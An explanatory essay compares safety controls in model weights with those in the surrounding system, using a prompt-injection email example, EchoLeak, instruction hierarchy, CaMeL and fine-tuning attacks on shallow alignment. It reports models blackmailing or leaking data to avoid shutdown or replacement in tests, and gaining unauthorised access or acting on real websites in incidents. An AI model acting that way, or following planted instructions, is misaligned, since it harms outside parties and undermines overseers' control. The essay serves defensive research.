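# Safety controls in model weights or in the surrounding system: which can be patched?

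## What it means to patch a safety control

A safety control in an AI system is any mechanism meant to stop the system from doing what its developer or operator has ruled out, such as explaining how to make a weapon or sending a user's files to a stranger. Many current AI products run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds. Companies then surround the weights with scaffolding: standing instructions, filters, and the software that lets a model send an email or open a file. A safety control can sit in the weights or in the scaffolding, and its location determines what fixing a flaw in it involves. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a reported way around the safeguards of the model Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls,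 and the company suspended the model for all users.

### One request, four places

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, and a user asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One message from an outsider contains a hidden instruction to forward a private file to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and forwards the file.

Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives almost the same example, in which an email asks for the user's last ten messages. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a similar flaw, called EchoLeak, in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw could have let an attacker extract sensitive data from a user's connected services. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot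 ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, though Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

A control can act at each step between the user's request and the forwarded file. The assistant's software joins the standing instructions, the request and the emails into one long text. A filter may screen the emails on the way in. The model reads the whole text and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, in this case the function that sends mail. Ordinary software then carries out or blocks the tool request.

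The standing instructions are the system prompt, which the developer or operator places before the user's text. The prompt predates the email, so it cannot respond to anything particular in it. It has an effect only because the model reads it. The fix here is to add a line telling the model to treat the contents of emails as material to summarise and never as orders. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a version of this in the Gemini assistant, where the software surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Microsoft (2025) goes further with Spotlighting, which marks or re-encodes the outside text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's words. Microsoft counts both as probabilistic defences, meaning they lower the odds of a successful attack without excluding one.

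A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. In the email case, it would read the outsider's message before the main model does. Developers would patch it by training it on this message and variants of it, so that the assistant drops the message and summarises the rest. Microsoft sells one such classifier, Prompt Shields, and updates it as new techniques appear. Classifiers also screen users' own requests. When one blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model. Classifiers rely on harmful text looking different from harmless text, and that difference may be shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion that con artists use on people.

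The model applies its weights to the system prompt, the user's request, the email, and the assistant's earlier actions together, so the weights are the natural place for a control that has to compare the email's instructions with what the user wanted. The fix is further training on emails with planted instructions, which rewards the model for continuing the user's task. If it works, the model never proposes to forward the file. But the model only produces text and cannot enforce anything on the software that acts on that text. If the training fails on some new wording, the weights provide no second check.

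The tool harness is the ordinary software that carries out a model's actions and sets its permissions, its sandbox (the closed-off area in which it runs) and its network access. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies "harness" to the whole surrounding scaffold, while Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails but counts tools separately. The narrower meaning is useful here because rules in code and written instructions fail in very different ways. The harness receives a structured request, such as one to send a file to an address, and can be patched with a rule that refuses any address not on an approved list or asks the user first. The rule works without information about the request's purpose. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic, since they can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model has been fooled.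 The guarantee extends only to what the rule covers, so a file can still go to the wrong person on the approved list. Nor can such a rule prevent harm that lies in the words of an answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, because there is no tool call to refuse.

Developers often change several parts of a system at once. When OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, its update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

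### How this differs from patching software

In ordinary computing, a patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a function. This is roughly the definition in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It relies on an assumption that usually goes unstated, that the fault has a specific location in the code. If one programmer set a permission wrongly or forgot to check an input, another can find the lines responsible, rewrite them, and show the change to a third.

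SQL injection is the standard example, and it superficially resembles the email case. On a badly written website, a visitor can type commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a form and the database will run them. The cure is to use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such cure exists for language models, because a model predicts the next token from a single stream and has no internal boundary between instructions and data that a repair could enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit the damage a fooled model can do.

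A fault in weights therefore has no address. Suppose the email assistant runs on a model with seven billion weights. No single one of them stores a rule like "obey instructions found in emails". The tendency comes from a great many weights acting together, and it overlaps with the tendency to obey the user, which the developer wants to keep. So the developer cannot go in and delete the fault. What the developer can do is collect examples $D$ of good behaviour, define a loss $L$ that measures how far the model's answers depart from them, and let an optimiser search for new weights:

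$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The optimiser may change a large share of them slightly, including many that also affect behaviour that was already fine. The resulting model behaves better on the examples and possibly on similar cases, but it contains no corrected line that a reviewer could read. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*: common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes that small code changes can often fix, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Their example is images altered to mislead a classifier, a problem on which researchers have made little progress in over a decade.

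One line of research tries to give a trained fix at least a separate file. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, leave the weights frozen and learn a short block of numbers $P$ that the software places in front of every input:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} L(P; D, \theta)$$

The block $P$ is trained first to imitate a safer model's answers and then to prefer them to the original model's. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the block contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 per cent of the model's size. In tests on small open models, it reduced toxic text substantially, whereas a plain instruction to generate safe responses barely helped. A vendor could send the block to customers as a file between major releases. Like a system prompt, the file can be added or left out at will, but its contents are no easier to read than the weights.

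The contrast with software has limits because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, some flaws in conventional computer systems also resist patching. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. The industry deals with both by patching particular exploits and adding defences around what it cannot repair.

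Whether a change is a patch also depends on what counts as the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone separate changes that eliminate a vulnerability from added controls, such as firewalls, that only make it harder to exploit. If the flaw is that the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the approved-address rule is not a patch, because the model still follows them. But if the flaw is that private files reach strangers, the rule removes it, at least for email, and retraining only makes it rarer. Comparing the four places requires the wider sense, in which a patch is any change to a deployed system that removes a known flaw in what the system does.

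### Five measures of patchability

Patchability is a matter of degree and has at least five parts. Most have counterparts in the routine Souppaya and Scarfone recommend for ordinary patches.

Time to fix is the time from the discovery of a flaw until the repair is working. Ordinary software can take days, weeks or months to patch. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix had rolled out by 11 June, when Willison (2025) wrote about it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Within one product, the time can vary considerably depending on which part is being fixed. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes rules that Google's engineers change by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

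Verifiability is the extent to which someone can show that a repair works. For an ordinary patch, administrators confirm that it is installed and has taken effect. For the address rule, a tester can read the code and try a forbidden address. The other three fixes need statistical tests, in which testers run many attacks and record the attack success rate, the share that produce the forbidden behaviour. Google does this by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off. The reliability of the measured rate depends on the set of attacks used.

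A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Ordinary patches also cause regressions, and can open a new security hole while closing the old one. In the email example, the address rule stops a user from writing to a new client until someone approves the address. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in emails might ignore a colleague's request that the user wanted it to handle. Classifiers block some harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it retrained for Fable 5 flagged more of them in routine coding work.

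A repair is durable if it survives an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A filter that looks for a known phrase is not very durable, because an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways. Repairs to code can fail too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing the same software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

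The last measure, reach, is how many of the copies in use get the repair, and whether anyone can remove it afterwards. The EchoLeak repair had wide reach because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had to do nothing. Reach is poor for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. Reach also depends on who controls each place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility for the security of AI agents among model developers, the companies that deploy the agents, tool providers and users. A firm that rents a model for its email assistant can usually rewrite the system prompt and the address rule the same day, but it has to wait for the developer to retrain the weights.

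These measures can conflict. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the oldest case, where deploying a patch quickly gives attackers less time but also leaves less time for testing, so more things break. People who build and study AI systems weigh the measures differently and hold three main views on where safety controls belong: mostly in the weights, mostly in the scaffolding, or in both, with a different job for each.

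## The case for training controls into the weights

People who want safety controls mostly in the weights think training can give a model a general disposition to behave safely, even in situations no rule-writer foresaw. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what the training does.

### How a safety behaviour gets into the weights

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has little tendency to refuse anything. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. The version that Meta had trained further for chat gave almost none.

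Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that difference. Developers collect pairs of a request $x$ and a good reply $r$, which for a harmful request is a refusal, and the optimiser minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the reply $r$ after reading $x$. Preference training comes next. The model writes several replies to the same request, and people or another model judge which is best. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely.

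Neither method shows the model the policy behind the judgments, so it has to infer the policy from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers first put the relevant part of the written safety policy in the system prompt and have a model use it to reason about a request. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results and discards the poor ones. The researchers then delete the policy text and train on what remains, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a scorer that has access to the policy. In effect, this training moves the policy from the system prompt into the weights. The training set need not be large, since *STAR-1* (2025), an open project in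 the same style, uses about 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 41,000.

The kind of training most relevant to the email assistant is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues developed at OpenAI (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). It ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split up requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to satisfy them all. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

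A second model, trained to fool the first, wrote the instructions planted in the web pages. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers collect attacks that work and train the model to respond properly to each. More recently, OpenAI used adversarial training to retrain the model for its Atlas browser.

### Four premises

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published defence of trained judgment. It describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow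 specific rules".

The case for training controls into the weights has four premises. A trained disposition covers cases nobody listed in advance. It stays with the weights, whatever software a customer builds around them. A filter outside the model is worse at interpreting text than the model it guards. And training adds no extra check to each request, so it doesn't raise the cost of running the model.

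Hardly anyone argues for relying on the weights alone. Anthropic runs classifiers around Claude, and Wallace and colleagues say their method complements outside guardrails such as asking the user to approve an action. The constitution also contrasts rules with judgment, which is a separate question from whether controls belong in the weights or the scaffolding. Training can instil rules too, and the constitution itself contains a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never break. Its argument applies to where controls belong only to the extent that scaffolding consists of fixed rules, which is true of a tool harness but much less so of a classifier.

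### Cases nobody listed

There is evidence that trained behaviour spreads beyond its examples. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, along with prompt injections through any tool except web browsing. Their model still resisted these unseen attacks up to 34 per cent better than a similar model that had not been trained to follow a hierarchy of instructions. Writing the same hierarchy into a system prompt worked far less well than training, though combining the two sometimes worked best.

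How far a behaviour spreads depends on what the training examples teach, and this is easy to get wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure in which Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well only reduced its rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers regenerated the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

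The researchers then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of different conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of imitation dilemmas, and training on it also gave better results on a broader test of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So a patch that copies the failing test can make the model pass that test while leaving most of the flaw in place.

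In a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised from.

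The same technique worked on a safety problem. Li and colleagues tested models acting as company email agents. The models learned that they might soon be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. Teaching the models the written policy before fine-tuning them cut misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one open model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. A version of deliberative alignment left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent, although it caught up on the second model with much more data.

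Li and colleagues also directly tested the constitution's preference for reasons over rules. Starting from five bare rules, they either explained each one or broke it into many detailed subrules of the same total length. Both changes improved behaviour in new situations. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety policies to justify harmful acts. In one model, the frequency of this failure fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with subrules. These results support giving reasons, but they hardly show that rules generalise badly, since the subrules also helped.

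All these blackmail and leaking tests examine a model's own bad choices in invented scenarios. None includes an attacker who adapts to get past the training, which is a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues measured a misconduct rate of zero for Opus 4.5, but they say this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

### Wherever the weights go

Anthropic sells Claude through its own apps, a developer platform and three large cloud companies. If a firm builds an email assistant on Claude with a careless system prompt and no filter, the assistant still has whatever safety controls were trained into the weights. Controls in the surrounding system don't carry over in this way, because each firm has to build or buy its own.

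A disposition trained into the weights may not show up in every setting, even when the weights are unchanged. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of plain conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains why the models blackmailed when they had tools and worked alone. In one of their tests, misconduct was much more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The values in Claude's answers also vary in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to measure how they differ between models and between languages.

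The disposition also does not reliably survive further training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, and after six steps of the optimiser its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can do the same. A developer that runs the fine-tuning service can defend against this by penalising changes to the first few tokens of a reply. With this method, Qi and colleagues held the rate after this kind of attack to 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

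In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) conclude that the usual safety training comes too late and is brittle, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. They filtered the pretraining text, rewrote harmful web material into safer forms, turned harmful prompts into dialogues that end in refusal, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could steer away from them. The attack success rate fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) calls safety acquired this early "native safety", and cites recent studies in which it survived later fine-tuning substantially better than safety from the usual methods. However, pretraining is the most awkward stage to return to when patching a flaw, because every later stage builds on it.

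### A few words deep

Six steps of training can undo so much, Qi and colleagues found, because the model's safety depends largely on the opening words of its replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology 96.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a similar phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6 per cent to as little as 2.1 per cent, even though it had no safety training.

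The arithmetic of text generation allows this shortcut. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product towards zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, the probability of continuing harmfully after a harmful start, can stay as large as in the base model. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models token by token and found most of the difference in the first few positions. Once a harmful reply was under way, the chat models' rate of completing it rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

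Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scorer rarely has a harmful continuation to penalise.

Qi and colleagues used this diagnosis to repair the model. They trained it on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep its other behaviour stable. In the most severe version of their test, where 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the attack's success rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The repair was much less effective against a different, automated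 attack, whose success rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the repaired model.

Later work has pushed the effect deeper into replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply grows longer, the model's internal state distinguishes it more clearly from harmless text, even though the model keeps writing it. This signal becomes readable when software interrupts the reply with the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The method therefore relies partly on the surrounding system, since something outside the weights has to insert the marker and act on the result.

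Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason before it answers, but this still seems to produce only a tendency to answer safely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and then drew eight answers to each harmful request. In a significant share of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the same weights could produce either a safe or an unsafe answer to the same request. The unsafe answers also stayed closer to the base model in their internal representations, which may mean that some of the older behaviour remained. The models had at most 14 billion weights, so the results may reveal little about the largest systems.

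### Understanding and cost

OpenAI's example of deliberative alignment is a good illustration of the premise about understanding. A user disguises a request for help in hiding from the police. The model works out what the text means, recognises the attempt to trick it, recalls the policy and refuses. A simple filter might not have recognised the request, but OpenAI did not test one on it, and a developer willing to pay for it could use a large model as the filter. A capable model can also find more ways to rationalise its behaviour, as the reinterpreted policies in Li and colleagues' experiment show. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate.

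Training a control into the weights adds no computation for simple refusals, which take no longer than any other answer. Reasoning models do need some extra computation, because they spend tokens on the policy at each request. This still saves some time compared with a long system prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that including the full policy every time slows the answer, and that the model may still miss a clause. Their remedy for unreliable answers is to generate eight and keep the one least like the base model's. With one fixed setting, this cut attack success by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by about 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge. It requires generating eight answers instead of one, and the selection happens outside the weights.

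### The planted email

The constitution covers a case almost identical to that of the email assistant. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and decide what to do based on what the user wants. Wallace and colleagues used a cruder solution, training the model to ignore every instruction it encounters while browsing or using tools.

Suppose the user has asked the assistant to deal with whatever the team needs, and a colleague's email asks for the latest budget. A model that ignores all instructions in emails would fail the user, and the approved-address rule can't determine what to do either. A model with the disposition Anthropic describes could send the budget to the colleague and still refuse the stranger. This is the best reason to want the control in the weights. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted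 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes some progress toward this by using five ranks of trust. Its method resolves conflicts between ranks more accurately than a standard method, with far less needless refusal. Wallace and colleagues had found that their model refused too often on two tests built from harmless requests that resemble attacks.

But the email assistant needs to handle every message correctly, including those written to fool it. If retraining cut the success rate of planted instructions to 1 per cent, an attacker who wrote to 500 employees could still expect to obtain about five files. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their own models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", and suggested further training and looking for changes to the model's architecture.

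## The case for putting controls outside the model

People who want safety controls mostly in the system around the model expect further training to make successful attacks rarer but never to rule them out. They argue that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and that even when it has this information, nothing inside it firmly separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

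### Requests that look the same

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known version of the argument from missing information. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, and a marketing department could ask for much the same text. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees.

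Suppose marketers and criminals send a model identical requests for an email, and the model refuses a share $r$ of them. It then refuses a share $r$ of the marketers' requests and fulfills a share $1-r$ of the criminals' requests. More training can change $r$ but can't make the model treat the two groups differently. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

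They find the same pattern in disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still supply a disinformation campaign with accurate news summaries, and the campaign could add the misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse after the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of queries from one account together and may be able to use a real attack as evidence of intent. They repeated the argument in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*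 (2025).

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on large language models usually ignores the particular application and focuses on questions such as whether the model will explain how to make a bomb.

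Still, the argument covers less than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse, and they expect their reasoning to apply less strongly to prompt injection. The email assistant's user is honest, and the model receives both the user's request and the outsider's message, so missing context explains little of the failure. Some of the defences they prefer are also outside the AI product. A mail scanner, for example, belongs to the recipient's email provider, so the model's developer can't patch it.

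### A deputy that anyone can confuse

For prompt injection, the more important argument is that language models lack a built-in distinction between instructions and other text. David C prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy" rather than to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Detecting attacks, marking outside text and training a model to rank its instructions all try to add the missing distinction.

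David C bases this argument on how models work, and he presents it as a strong possibility because he has no proof. A model with no built-in boundary might still learn to respect one almost every time. His disagreement with people who favour training is therefore largely about whether that is reliable enough when an attacker chooses the text. It probably is for a chatbot that recommends films, but for an assistant with access to a company's files, David C wants designers to assume the worst and ask what a stranger could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If they can't accept the answer, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

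He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads something from a party keeps only that party's privileges. The email assistant would therefore lose access to private files and the function that sends mail as soon as it opened the outsider's message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice about which privilege to remove. It lists three properties an agent can have:

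- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant, which normally has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, so the planted instruction never arrives. The developer could instead keep private data away from it, so there is nothing worth stealing, but an email assistant that can't read the inbox is not much use. The third option is to let it write only to trusted recipients, or to have a person check each draft before it goes out. The approved-address rule is a version of this third design.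 The model can still be fooled in each design, but the attacker no longer gets the file.

### A request and an enforced rule

These designs work only if something other than the model enforces them, and much of the scaffolding doesn't enforce anything. For example, the model's weights determine whether it follows the system prompt or the instructions in an attacker's email. A rule coded into the tool harness, however, blocks requests to a forbidden address even if the attacker has fooled the model.

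A system prompt can be patched as quickly as scaffolding, but like weights it is unreliable, and Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that it can be even less reliable than training. The claim that safety belongs in "the system" is therefore ambiguous. David C's and Meta's arguments support code that limits what a model can do, but they give little support to longer prompts.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been given to understand that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. The models were acting on a false description of their surroundings, not breaking a rule against going online. A network with no route to the internet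 would have contained them whatever they believed.

Some tools enforce controls through the operating system. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes one called nono, which gives an agent a fixed list of permissions at startup. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the list, and the model cannot override it.

### CaMeL

A list of approved addresses is crude because it applies the same rule to a lunch menu and a payroll file. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed a more discriminating system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on dealing with prompt injection through design. CaMeL leaves the models' weights unchanged and changes what each model can read and do.

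CaMeL splits the work between two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request, not the contents of any email, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts what the program needs, such as a date, an address or a summary.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It attaches a record to every piece of data that shows where the data came from and who may read it. When the program combines several values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into a new value $v$, the records combine too:

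$$\text{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \text{sources}(u_i), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \text{readers}(u_i)$$

A value computed from other values keeps all of their sources, and only people allowed to read every one of those values may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these sources and read permissions against a security policy written in code. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

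For the original request, to summarise the morning's messages, the privileged model writes a program that fetches the messages, passes them to the quarantined model and displays the result. The outsider's instruction to forward a file reaches the quarantined model and may well fool it. But the program contains no step that sends mail, and the quarantined model cannot add one.

A request to send the budget to whoever asked for it is harder. Now the program has to send mail, and it has to take the address from the emails. Debenedetti and colleagues use a similar case, in which a user wants to send a colleague a document and the address is in some meeting notes. Splitting the models doesn't solve this, because an attacker can leave the plan alone and supply a different address. The records solve it. Suppose the policy allows the assistant to send a file to an address taken from an email only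 if

$$\text{recipients} \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{file})$$

Software that tracks who may read each file can send the budget to a colleague on the team and withhold it from a stranger, as long as someone has correctly recorded the team's members as its permitted readers. Trained judgment seemed to have the advantage here, because a rule that checks only for approved addresses doesn't account for which file is being sent.

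CaMeL guarantees that text from an untrusted source cannot change the program produced from the user's request, and that no tool call that violates the policy goes ahead. If the interpreter is correct and the policy is sensible, this holds however cleverly an attacker words the email, because it doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for agents that use email, banking, travel and workplace chat tools, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with the guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of system without the defence.

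The guarantee covers actions, so a false summary can still reach the user. If the planted email causes the quarantined model to report that a supplier has changed its bank details, the user may read this and make the payment themselves. An attacker may also learn private facts indirectly, for instance from whether the program carries out a step that depends on them. Users who have to approve too many actions may start approving them without looking.

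CaMeL also fails, by design, on tasks where the emails determine what to do. If the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the team needs, the privileged model can't write the program, because it doesn't know what the team has asked for. Letting it read the emails would expose it to prompt injection again. People who favour trained judgment care most about open-ended requests like this.

### Turning off the internet

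Developers use the crudest version of this approach when their training has visibly failed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in ways Anthropic did not intend. In one case, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

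Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press reports that the company had already done this for some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and will keep the wider suspension until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

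Many of the incidents involved tasks that were ambiguous or impossible to complete. To fix that in the weights, Anthropic would have to train Claude to recognise an impossible task and stop, then test whether it also stops on other impossible tasks. Anthropic can disconnect the tests from the internet without knowing why the model misbehaved, and doing so also prevents unforeseen kinds of harm to outside websites.

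The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar change and no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

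Neither response would work as a fix for customers, who often buy an agent because it can use the web. Testing also suffers, because an evaluation without live websites is a poorer guide to how a model behaves on them. The suspension is good evidence that a company can contain a model faster than it can retrain one, but much weaker evidence about whether the permanent fix belongs in the model or in the system around it.

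### Harmful answers

A tool harness has no action to block when the answer itself is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. They think developers should train models to refuse sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used, and they make a similar exception for memorised copyrighted text.

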